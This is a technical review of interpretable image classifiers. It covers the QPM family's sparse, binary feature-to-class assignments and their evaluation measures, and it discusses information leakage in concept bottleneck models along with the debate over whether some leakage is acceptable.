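Norrenbrock and colleagues begin by training an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features. They add a term to the training objective that encourages the features that matter for a prediction to respond to different regions of the image.

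An optimization program then decides which 50 features to keep and which five of them each species gets. Let u_j be 1 if the program keeps feature j, and let w_jk be 1 if it assigns feature j to class k. Otherwise they are 0. The program maximizes

Z = Σ_k Σ_j a_jk w_jk u_j − Σ_i Σ_j r_ij u_i u_j + Σ_j b_j u_j

The term a_jk is the correlation, across the training images, between the activation of feature j and membership in class k, so the first sum is large if each class gets features that predict it well. The term r_ij measures how similarly features i and j correlate with the classes, and subtracting it penalizes keeping redundant features. The term b_j is higher when feature j's activation is concentrated in a small area, which should favor parts of a bird over the whole bird.

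The solution must also satisfy three constraints:

- Σ_j u_j = 50
- Σ_j w_jk u_j = 5 for every class k
- Σ_j w_jk w_jl u_j ≤ 4 for any two different classes k and l

The number of features is fixed, and every class has exactly five. No two classes have the same five, because they would then always get identical scores.

The exact problem is too large to solve directly, so the group adds the constraints step by step, only for the classes that violate them. A standard solver then usually needs less than four hours for CUB and about 11 hours for ImageNet. Spending three days on a more exact solution improved the objective by only 0.5% and did not improve accuracy.

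Finally, the group fixes the assignment and trains the extractor for another 40 passes through the data. At the start of this stage, the 50 features are those the ordinary network had learned. Since each feature now counts equally for all of its classes, training pushes it toward something these classes share.

QPM works better when every class has exactly five features. Requiring only an average of five lowered accuracy on CUB from 85.1% to 84.3%, and species with fewer features had more class-specific ones. The ban on negative links could be a drawback on other data. If every species but one had a black beak, the shortest description of the exception would be "no black beak", which QPM cannot represent.

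### Binary links and graded features

In the finished model, the score of a class is the sum of its five activations. If S_k is the set of features assigned to class k, then

s_k = Σ_{j in S_k} c_j

The link between a feature and a class is binary, with no weights to interpret and no constant, but the activation c_j remains graded. Park and colleagues instead use binary activations and graded weights.

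This difference affects what a user can easily read. QPM describes a species with five features, which a user can study before seeing any photograph, while an implicit concept bottleneck model uses hundreds of weights. For a single photograph, Park and colleagues' implicit concept bottleneck model is easier to read because it shows which concepts are present. QPM shows five activations of different strengths, and the user has to judge what a middling one means.

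Binary links also make similar classes easy to compare. In one QPM, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird share four of their five features. The shared activations cancel, so only the two remaining features decide between the species. The Bronzed Cowbird's unshared feature responds to its red eye, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart. A user can therefore predict that the model will confuse them when the eye is hidden. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a similar error on ImageNet, where a QPM distinguished Dobermans from Rottweilers only by the head and mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler when its head was out of view.

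Such close pairs are rare in QPM. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report in *CHiQPM* that only about 0.13% of CUB species pairs, or about 26 of 19,900, share four features. Their new version, CHiQPM, finds the class pairs that are most similar in the original network and makes the optimization program produce at least that many close pairs, which is 100 on CUB.

This change brought back some of the pressure toward class detectors. When two species differ in one feature, only that feature can improve the choice between them. In an example with typical activations, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that that feature's gradient was about 4,000 times as large as those of the shared features. Training therefore pushes the feature to respond to anything typical of its species, not just to the eye. To counter this, they added a term that rewards all five features of the correct class equally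 and penalizes activation of the other 45.

### Three measures

Nobody has a direct measure of interpretability, so the group scores the properties it wants one by one.

Contrastiveness measures how clearly a feature is either active or inactive. For each feature, the group fits two bell curves to its activations across the training images and computes how much the curves overlap:

Contrastiveness = 1 − (1/N) Σ_j overlap_j

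If the activations form two separate groups, the overlap is close to 0 and the score is close to 1. The score is the nearest counterpart to binarity in this work, although activations within the upper group may still vary in strength. Despite its name, it does not measure how well an explanation contrasts two classes. It also does not identify class detectors, since they too can be clearly active or inactive.

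Class-Independence measures generality. Let m_j be the lowest activation of feature j in any training image. The share of the feature's activation that falls on class k is

φ_jk = Σ_{x in class k} (c_j(x) − m_j) / Σ_{all x} (c_j(x) − m_j)

For each feature, the group takes the class with the largest share and then averages over the features:

Class-Independence = 1 − (1/N) Σ_j max_k φ_jk

The score measures how a feature's activation is spread across classes, not how consistent it is within a class. In the example with four animals, "has a trunk" scores 0 because all of its activation falls on elephants, and "striped" scores 0.5 because zebras and tigers each account for half. A feature that is equally active for 20 equally common species scores 0.95. A feature with random activations on CUB would score about 0.995, so a high value can mean that a feature is either general or uninformative.

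Structural Grounding tests whether classes that look alike to people also have similar descriptions in the model. For each CUB species, the group lists the share of photographs in which annotators marked each of the 312 attributes. It computes the similarity of these lists for every two species (as the cosine of the angle between them) and picks the 25 most similar pairs:

Structural Grounding = (sum of the model's similarities) / (sum of the annotated similarities)

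Both sums cover those 25 pairs. In QPM, the similarity of two species is the number of features they share divided by five, so it cannot exceed 0.8. The annotated similarity of the two cowbirds is 0.97. If the other pairs are about as similar, QPM could score at most a little over 80%. The measure compares whole descriptions, so a model could score well even if none of its features matched a human attribute.

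### Results on birds and on ImageNet

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared QPM with its two predecessors and with two prototype-based models, PIP-Net and ProtoPool. They also tested a sparse head on the unchanged features of an ordinary network. All the models used ResNet-50, and the CUB photographs were cropped to the bird. The scores are percentages.

| Model on CUB | Accuracy | Features | Features per class | Class-Independence | Contrastiveness | Structural Grounding |
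|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 34.0 |
| Sparse head only | 78.0 | 809 | 5 | 97.8 | 74.0 | 2.5 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 731 | 12 | 75.6 | 99.5 | 6.7 |
| ProtoPool | 79.4 | 202 | 202 | 96.9 | 76.7 | 13.9 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 50 | 5 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 50 | 5 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 50 | 5 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 47.9 |

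QPM was 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network, while a sparse head without fine-tuning was 8.6 points less accurate. Fine-tuning the features for their new roles is therefore essential. QPM was only 0.4 points more accurate than Q-SENN, and its accuracy varied by about 0.3 points between runs.

The ordinary network has the highest Class-Independence, even though the group wants to replace its features. The score is useful mainly for showing that PIP-Net's features are more class-specific. Even so, an average of 24% of a PIP-Net feature's activation falls on its strongest class, so some of its features are class detectors but the typical one is not. QPM has both high Class-Independence and high Contrastiveness, while PIP-Net and the ordinary network each have only one of the two.

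High Contrastiveness is also less impressive in some other networks. An ordinary Swin Transformer, a relative of ViT, already scored 98.3% on CUB, and turning it into a QPM raised its score only to 98.5%.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 50 features must serve 100 classes each on average. The group reports no results there for PIP-Net or ProtoPool.

| Model on ImageNet | Accuracy | Class-Independence | Contrastiveness |
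|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1 | 99.4 | 71.6 |
| Sparse head only | 58.0 | 99.4 | 71.7 |
| SLDD-Model | 72.7 | 98.6 | 93.4 |
| Q-SENN | 74.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 |
| QPM | 74.2 | 99.1 | 89.3 |

Q-SENN is slightly more accurate than QPM, and both of QPM's predecessors have higher Contrastiveness. CHiQPM later reached 75.3% accuracy and 99.9% Contrastiveness on ImageNet, reducing the accuracy loss relative to the ordinary network from 1.9 points to 0.8.

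CHiQPM also raised Structural Grounding on CUB to 75.0%, not far below the ceiling. Some increase was to be expected, since its extra constraint forces similar classes to share features. But the original network determined which classes counted as similar without using the human annotations, so the result shows that the network's class similarities largely match those in the annotations.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker because the dataset has no attribute labels, so Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP's similarity between class names instead. QPM scored 34.5%, the SLDD-Model 36.9% and the ordinary network 17.9%. The researchers distrust this substitute, which rated "hog" and "tank" as more alike than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman".

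QPM uses five features per class for the sake of human readers. With ten per class, its accuracy on CUB rose to 85.7%, its Class-Independence to 98.1% and its Structural Grounding to 52.3%. Compactness therefore slightly reduces generality, although the group wants both.

Shared features may also make a model less dependent on accidental cues. In TravelingBirds, a variant of CUB, each species appears against one kind of background during training and against random backgrounds during testing. Without cropping, the ordinary network's accuracy was 33.8%, QPM's was 64.7% and Q-SENN's was 67.0%. A background that appears with only one species is little help in learning a feature that must apply to 20. But PIP-Net reached 59.4% despite its class detectors, so most of the gain probably comes from training with few features per class rather than from generality.

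### DINO-QPM

QPM requires training the whole network. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) leaves the main network unchanged and trains only a small addition. The main network is DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on images without labels. It produces one list of numbers for each patch of the image and another for the whole image. Classifiers usually rely on the whole-image list, but *DINO-QPM* discards it because nobody can trace its contents to a place in the image.

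They add a small four-layer network that turns each patch's numbers into 512 new features. A feature's activation for the image is its average over the patches. The same optimization program then selects 50 features and assigns five to each class. During fine-tuning, extra terms penalize activation to discourage features from responding to the background.

The table compares the results on uncropped CUB photographs. Plausibility, a new measure, is the share of the activation behind a prediction that falls inside a slightly widened outline of the bird.

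| Model on uncropped CUB | Accuracy | Plausibility | Class-Independence | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on DINOv2 | 87.9 | 42.6 | 99.2 | 59.2 |
| QPM with ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |

DINO-QPM was slightly more accurate than a linear head on the same network, though DINOv2's developers got better results from a more elaborate linear head. Much of DINO-QPM's lead over the earlier QPM comes from its stronger underlying network. It was also 10 points more accurate than its own dense version, which used all 512 features for every class and reached 78.1%. However, the dense version also lacked the penalties on activation, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the feature maps raised accuracy considerably, so the gain does not come from the short descriptions alone.

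The drop in Class-Independence may come from features responding less to species they are not assigned to, rather than from a return to class detectors. If features responded only to their assigned species, which average 20 per feature, the strongest species would account for at least 5% of a feature's activation on average, and Class-Independence could not exceed 95%. The ResNet version reaches 96.8% only because its features are also somewhat active for other species. DINO-QPM suppresses much of this extra activation, which lowers the score even if the features remain just as general.

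The method depends on the choice of network. With the original DINO, accuracy on CUB was only 37.1%. DINOv2 needs "registers", extra slots that store information about the whole image. Without them, the network stores this information in some of the image patches, and accuracy fell to 83.3%.

### Features with several meanings

A feature that serves 20 species may represent one property they all share, or it may combine several unrelated properties, each found in a few of them. Class-Independence does not distinguish the two cases. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings remain likely in QPM and are hard to measure, so they did not score how well individual features match human concepts.

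The researchers examined one case, the feature for the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. When they compared only the two cowbirds, a red eye raised the activation by almost four times its average. Across all species, the feature was much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things. The researchers suggest that such a feature has one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset. Training would allow this because a stray activation rarely changes the prediction if the other four features of the wrong class are inactive. They call this evidence anecdotal. If the pattern is common, a user can trust the feature when comparing the two cowbirds but cannot give it a single name.

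Nauta and colleagues warned of this danger when they designed PIP-Net. In their example, children in a picture are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A model with few prototypes may learn a single one that responds to both, which predicts happiness perfectly but matches no human concept. To prevent this, they first trained the prototypes without labels, so that two altered versions of the same patch received the same prototype. This makes mixed features less likely, but PIP-Net's prototypes tend to become class detectors. QPM discourages class detectors, though it can still learn mixed features.

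Mixed features also make naming harder. For Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP to pick the CUB attribute that best described each feature, then checked the choice against the human annotations. On average, the chosen attribute ranked 43rd of 312, compared with about 157th for a random choice. Some features may track properties that CUB does not list, in which case the ranking understates how well the method works. The group wrote that finding out whether people can understand the features would require experiments with human subjects.

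## Whether concepts may carry more than their stated value

A feature in a QPM can respond to several properties, so its activation may give the head more information than any single name for the feature suggests. Models with named concepts have a similar problem, because the number a network outputs for "striped" may also depend on the animal's legs, the background or the species. Some researchers hold that a concept should pass on only its stated value. Others accept extra information, or even consider it necessary, as long as predictions still improve when users correct the concepts.

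### How a probability can encode a class

Suppose a model must tell zebras, tigers and lions apart in a set with equal numbers of photographs of each, and "striped" is its only concept. The concept's true value is 1 for zebras and tigers and 0 for lions. A head that receives only this value recognizes every lion but has to guess between zebras and tigers, so it classifies two thirds of the photographs correctly.

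Now suppose the extractor passes on probabilities and outputs 0.9 for zebras, 0.6 for tigers and 0.1 for lions. All three round to the right value, so the concept predictions look perfect. With these scores, the head also gets every class right:

- zebra: 20 × striped − 11.5
- tiger: 10 × striped − 4
- lion: 0

A zebra scores 6.5 as a zebra and 5 as a tiger, while a tiger scores 0.5 as a zebra and 2 as a tiger. According to the explanation, the model recognized the zebra by its stripes. But tigers have stripes too, so the model must be using something else, which it has encoded in the probability of "striped". The true value of "striped" has 0.92 bits of mutual information with the label and the probability has 1.58 bits, so the concept leaks about two thirds of a bit.

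Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a user sees a stripes probability of 0.6 for a tiger that clearly has stripes and raises it to 1, the zebra score becomes 8.5 and the tiger score 6, so the prediction changes from tiger to zebra.

Joint training can reward such a code. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. On zebras and tigers, the leaking model's concept error is on average 0.31 higher than that of a model that outputs exactly 1 for every striped animal, but its class error is about 0.25 instead of 0.69, the value for a coin toss. If both errors have equal weight, leakage therefore lowers the total. To reverse this, concept error would need about 1.4 times the weight of class error. A head with larger weights could use even smaller differences in probability.

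*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts records. Training may therefore push the model to encode signs of spread in the value for tumor grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

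### The discovery of leakage

In 2021 two groups showed that leakage occurs in practice. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained CBMs to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using one concept at a time, for ten concepts. They also predicted the grade from the true value of each concept, which should be about the best a one-concept model can do. The jointly trained models had root-mean-square errors between 0.44 and 0.50, much lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 obtained from the true values. When they trained the head separately, on true concept values, the errors were close to those obtained from the true values. They concluded that separate training might be the only way to make a CBM work as intended.

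Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the extractor had learned nothing about the task. They trained an extractor to detect two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a head to predict from the two probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so both concepts were always absent and the head should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The head had learned to use variation in the probabilities, which followed the main direction in which the digits differed from one another.

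The experiment used small networks, but it separates two causes of leakage. Joint training rewards the extractor for encoding the class. Graded values carry extra information even without that reward, and a head trained on them can use that information.

Mahinpei and colleagues also suggested using the effect to check the list of concepts. If a head predicts better from graded concepts than from rounded ones, the list may be wrong or too coarse for the task. In the example with three animals, accuracy would be 100% with graded concepts and 67% with rounded ones, so the designer would know to look for a concept that separates zebras from tigers.

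### Two kinds of leakage and their measures

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, the extra information is about the label. In interconcept leakage, it is about another concept. If Ĉ_i is the model's representation of concept i, C_i and C_j are the true values of two concepts and Y is the label, the definitions are

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)  (concepts-task leakage)

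I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)  (interconcept leakage)

The same information can count as both. In the example, the probability for "striped" separates zebras from tigers, so it also indicates which striped animals have manes.

Parisini and colleagues turned both definitions into scores. Across the models they tested, the scores were good predictors of how much interventions helped. They traced leakage to incomplete lists of concepts, too little weight on concept errors, overly flexible representations and unsuitable heads.

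Debole and colleagues measure leakage without estimating mutual information. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. As they add concepts in this order, they compare how well the learned and true values predict the label. If the learned values of almost irrelevant concepts predict the label well, those values contain leaked information. In one of their examples, the concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

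A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based CBM had almost no leakage of either kind, but only because it bypassed the concepts and predicted the label from the image.

### Hard concepts

The simplest remedy is to round each concept's value to 0 or 1. If zebras and tigers both receive a 1 for "striped", the head can no longer use that value to tell them apart. The extractor could still learn to encode the class through wrong values, such as a 0 for "striped" on tigers, so one can also train it without the class labels. Parisini and colleagues reserve the term "hard CBM" for models with both safeguards.

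Galliamov and colleagues tested all four combinations on CUB in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. Concept accuracy was 95.6% every time, but class accuracy differed:

| Class accuracy on CUB | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| Hard concepts | 65.0% | 64.4% |

Only the combination of soft concepts and joint training gave a clear gain. Leakage would explain this pattern, because joint training pushes the extractor to encode extra information and soft concepts leave room for it. The concepts were no more accurate, so their accuracy cannot explain the gain.

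Hard concepts therefore lower accuracy by about 6 points here. Havasi and colleagues, who introduced hard CBMs, tried to recover the loss by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could use the earlier ones. They also tried adding a side channel. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel improves accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

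### Training against leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue for another remedy in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which keeps graded values but penalizes the extra information during training. An ordinary CBM has to make each concept predictable from its unit, but the unit can also hold other information. It could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

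Their minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information about the image X that remains in unit Z_j once the true concept value is known. For a binary concept, the unit has a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. Zebras and tigers both have stripes, so training pulls the stripes unit toward 3 for both and penalizes any difference between its values. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which hides small differences that remain.

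To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties from the list of concepts. They estimated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the units removed, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. They used two image sets of simple objects (MPI3D and Shapes3D) and three sets of photographs, including AwA2, which shows 50 kinds of animals. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the minimal CBM under the strongest penalty.

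| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple objects, the penalty removed all measured leakage, and accuracy fell sharply because the listed concepts carry little information about the label. Two models that pass on only zeros and ones had similarly low accuracies, 24.2% and 29.7%, so rounding was about as strict as the penalty. On photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and removed much less leakage, especially on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult for varied images.

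Because concept accuracy hardly changed, they think the lower accuracy shows that the ordinary models relied partly on information outside the concepts, and they do not regard it as a defect. In their tests on photographs, correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's error, and weak or moderate penalties gave the best results under interventions.

Galliamov and colleagues report that a similar penalty can raise accuracy. Their training objective limits the total information the concepts carry about the image and rewards information about the label. On CUB, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for soft concepts with joint training, and from 64.4% to as much as 69.1% for hard concepts with separate training. In the soft model, a score for how much concepts reveal about one another fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

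These gains probably did not come from a tighter bottleneck. In Galliamov and colleagues' measurements, ordinary CBMs kept less information about the image than the penalized versions did. They explain that ordinary CBMs discard useful information along with the rest, while theirs discard only what is irrelevant to the task. But concepts-task leakage also consists of task-relevant information, and their objective rewards keeping that information whether or not it belongs to the concept. The score that fell measures a different kind of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues target the extra information more directly, and their results suggest that removing it usually lowers accuracy.

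### The case for some leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga defends the permissive view in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will require. If a list lacks "scales", for example, a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognizing reptiles. Lists written by language models have not solved the problem, since networks that use these lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A designer must either let extra information through or accept lower accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people will use the less accurate model.

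Two designs let information through on purpose. A hybrid CBM adds unlabeled units next to the concepts, and the head uses both. A concept embedding model represents each concept by two lists of numbers, one for its presence and one for its absence. If p is the predicted probability of the concept, the head receives

p × (list for presence) + (1 − p) × (list for absence)

An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. Both lists depend on the image, so the selected one can still carry information beyond the concept's value.

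Espinosa Zarlenga counts the unlabeled units of a hybrid CBM as a form of leakage. These units are also a side channel, so they can carry extra information without affecting the value for "striped", whereas encoding that information in the value itself, as 0.6 or 0.9, corrupts it.

He calls leakage benign if it satisfies two conditions. For both, he assumes that each representation has a part that an intervention changes, C̄_i, and a remainder, R_i. R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

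- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

Sufficiency means that the remainder supplies all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts. Localization means that the part a user can change contributes as much information about the label as the true concept would.

Both conditions can hold in the example with three animals. Suppose "striped" is always correct and an extra unit tracks manes, which all zebras, no tigers and half of the lions have. "Striped" leaves out two thirds of a bit of the image's information about the label, and the extra unit supplies all of it. "Striped" contributes 0.92 bits whether or not the extra unit's value is known. The model can recognize every animal, and the value for "striped" refers only to stripes.

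To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. For each training image, the model replaces all predicted concepts with their true values, keeps the extra information and predicts the class again. The added term is the error of this second prediction. With a sufficiently flexible head, the lowest error it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change the first term on the right, so it can reduce the error only by increasing the second, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

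The objective has no term for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to emerge anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept value that is already available is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. He found some support for this in a network trained without a penalty for wrong concept predictions. During training, he replaced the outputs of 22 of its units with true concept values and penalized the resulting class errors. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units learned to predict their concepts fairly well.

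### The experiment with 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga made CUB incomplete by keeping only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. His strict model had a head trained separately on true concept values. His permissive model was a hybrid CBM with 500 extra units, trained with the added term. He compared concept predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%.

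| Model | Class accuracy | Concept ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Strict CBM | 47.6% | 93.9% |
| Hybrid CBM with the added term | 73.3% | 93.7% |

The hybrid was almost 26 points more accurate and recognized the concepts about equally well. Corrections also improved its accuracy, and after several of them it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the added term, corrections barely helped a hybrid of this size.

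It is less clear that missing information caused the strict model's low accuracy. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also used 22 concepts on CUB, and they added a linear head that receives the true concept values for comparison. They ran the same tests on AwA2 with all 85 concepts and with only 9.

| Class accuracy | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
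|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on true concepts | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

On CUB, the true values of the 22 concepts would allow 84.9% accuracy, far higher than any of the models achieved. Most of the hard CBM's errors therefore come from mispredicted concepts. Such mistakes probably reduce accuracy more when the list is short, because few other concepts can compensate for them. With all 112 concepts, the hard CBM was as accurate as the ordinary network.

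However, 84.9% is not a realistic target. The "true" values on CUB are majority votes for each species, so they give the head information that it could not always get from the image. Corrections on CUB therefore look more helpful than they would with labels for individual photographs.

AwA2 with 9 concepts supports Espinosa Zarlenga's argument more directly. A linear head given the correct concept values reached only 76.2%, while models with extra information reached about 92%. Predicting the 9 concepts more accurately could not close that gap with a linear head.

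### What the weights can show

Even if leakage helps accuracy, the hybrid model's head may use the concepts differently from the strict model's. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five units with the largest weights for each species in each model and counted how many the two models shared.

| Models compared | Average overlap out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Two strict models with different random starts | 4.45 |
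| Hybrid with the added term and strict model | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without the added term and strict model | 2.01 |

Five units picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would share, on average, only about 0.05 units with the strict model's five, so the observed overlap is strong evidence that both heads rely on the same concepts for a species. This agreement is partly a direct result of training, because both heads are trained on true concept values, the hybrid's through the added term.

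The overlap is much weaker evidence of how the hybrid reaches its predictions. A unit's contribution is its weight times its activation, and the 500 extra units have no fixed scale. If an extra unit's activations were ten times as large and its weight a tenth as large, every prediction would stay the same, but the unit might drop out of the top five. Many small contributions can also add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid's much higher accuracy suggests that the extra units often determine the prediction.

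The comparison also cannot detect extra information encoded in a concept's own value. A head that tells tigers from zebras by whether "striped" is 0.6 or 0.9 has a large weight on that concept, but so might a head that uses it only for its stated meaning. A more informative test would replace the extra units' activations with their averages and measure how many predictions change.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who does not claim that the overlap settles the matter, argues that critics call leaky models less interpretable without defining interpretability in a testable way, and that the usual measures show no loss. He adds that even a strict model can explain only part of its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. This last argument confuses explaining a prediction with explaining why it is correct. An incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but it can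 fully explain why a strict model chose that species, because the head received nothing else. A hybrid model gives up that guarantee in exchange for accuracy.

The two sides disagree less about how to design models than about principle. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future models could have an additional unit for the missing information, so that each concept unit carries only its stated value. Such a model would be a hybrid CBM with a penalty on leakage into the concepts. The two sides still disagree about whether predictions that depend on the additional unit are interpretable. By Park and colleagues' definition of completeness, the named concepts in such a model would not be complete.

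### Correct interventions that do harm

The permissive view relies heavily on interventions, so it matters whether benign leakage makes them safe. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga among them, proved that it does not. Their counterexample has a known concept C and a missing one U, each 0 or 1, and the model must predict a number, for example

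Y = C + 3U

An extra unit stores 1 if U differs from the model's prediction of C, and 0 if they are equal. The head can therefore recover U by comparing the extra unit with the predicted concept. Suppose C and U are both 1, so the correct output is 4, but the extractor wrongly predicts 0 for C. The extra unit stores 1. The two values differ, so the head computes U as 1 and outputs 3. A user now corrects C to 1. The two values match, so the head computes U as 0 and outputs 1, which increases the error from 1 to 3.

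Replacing the 3 in the formula with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large. Localization holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency nearly holds if the extractor rarely makes mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions concern only the representation, while the effect of an intervention also depends on the head. The proof shows that even the best head for the uncorrected model can turn corrections into errors.

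Verghese and colleagues then looked for such harm on CUB. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Correcting all the concepts increased the average error without the added term and reduced it slightly with the term. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the error was at some point higher than before any correction. Users are likely to stop at such points, since few would check all 50 concepts.

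The researchers reduced the problem by adding a term that penalizes any single correction that increases the error. The share of sequences with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, while class accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was frequent but small, since the largest increase in a sequence averaged 0.0054 on the training objective's scale of error with only the first term, and 0.0004 with the new one added. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more information about the species, the situation in which Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

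Marcou and colleagues address a likely cause, which is that correcting a concept leaves the extra units unchanged. Their model learns how concepts and extra units vary together, and it adjusts the related extra units when a user corrects a concept. Correcting all 22 concepts on CUB raised accuracy from 68.2% to more than 90%. The training term was still essential for large side channels. Without it, corrections had almost no effect when the model had 500 extra units.

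### Concepts without true values

All these definitions compare a concept's representation with its true value. An implicit concept has no true value, because nobody specified in advance what it should represent. If a binary unit is on for zebras and off for tigers, that pattern defines the concept, and the head receives exactly the concept's value. By this standard, Park and colleagues' model cannot leak.

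The model also has no trade-off between leakage and accuracy, because it has no fixed list of concepts and so needs no side channel. The extra units of a hybrid CBM resemble implicit concepts, but they are usually graded and nobody tries to name them.

The problem returns once someone names the concept. Suppose a language model calls a unit "striped", but the unit is on for zebras and off for tigers photographed in tall grass. Unlike the unit, the name has a true value for each photograph, because people can check whether stripes are present. If the unit reveals more about the class than the presence of stripes does, there is concepts-task leakage relative to the name. Measuring this leakage requires stripe labels for at least a sample of images.

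Binary values limit how much extra information a single unit can carry, but a set of units can still carry a lot. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless binary concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Eight binary units are enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code, and Park and colleagues' networks have hundreds of units.

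Interventions on implicit concepts also depend on the name. A user who sees stripes on a tiger would switch the unit named "striped" from 0 to 1. If the unit separates zebras from tigers in tall grass, this correction makes the model more likely to predict "zebra", just as raising 0.6 to 1 did in the model with probabilities.

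## What making concepts binary costs and what it removes

A binary concept is either on or off, so its strength can't carry extra information or record how much of a property is present. How much this matters depends on what the concepts are for. Image classifiers perform almost as well with a binary last layer, but models that must reconstruct their input from binary features perform considerably worse.

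### The binarity score

Park and colleagues measure how close a layer's outputs are to 0 and 1 before rounding:

binarity score = (number of outputs below 0.01 or above 0.99) / (number of all outputs)

The table compares several ways of making the last layer of WideResNet's feature extractor binary, showing the score before rounding and the accuracy after it. The last row shows an ordinary network in which, after training, each feature was set to 0 if it was below its median and 1 if it was above.

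| Method | CIFAR-10 binarity | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 binarity | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, scale 10 | 3.9% | 95.5% | 14.3% | 77.8% |
| Sigmoid, scale 50 | 40.4% | 95.7% | 60.5% | 78.6% |
| Sigmoid, scale 100 | 73.3% | 95.3% | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| Sigmoid, scale 1,000 | 99.7% | 79.3% | 99.8% | 56.3% |
| Straight-through estimator | 100% | 94.3% | 100% | 74.8% |
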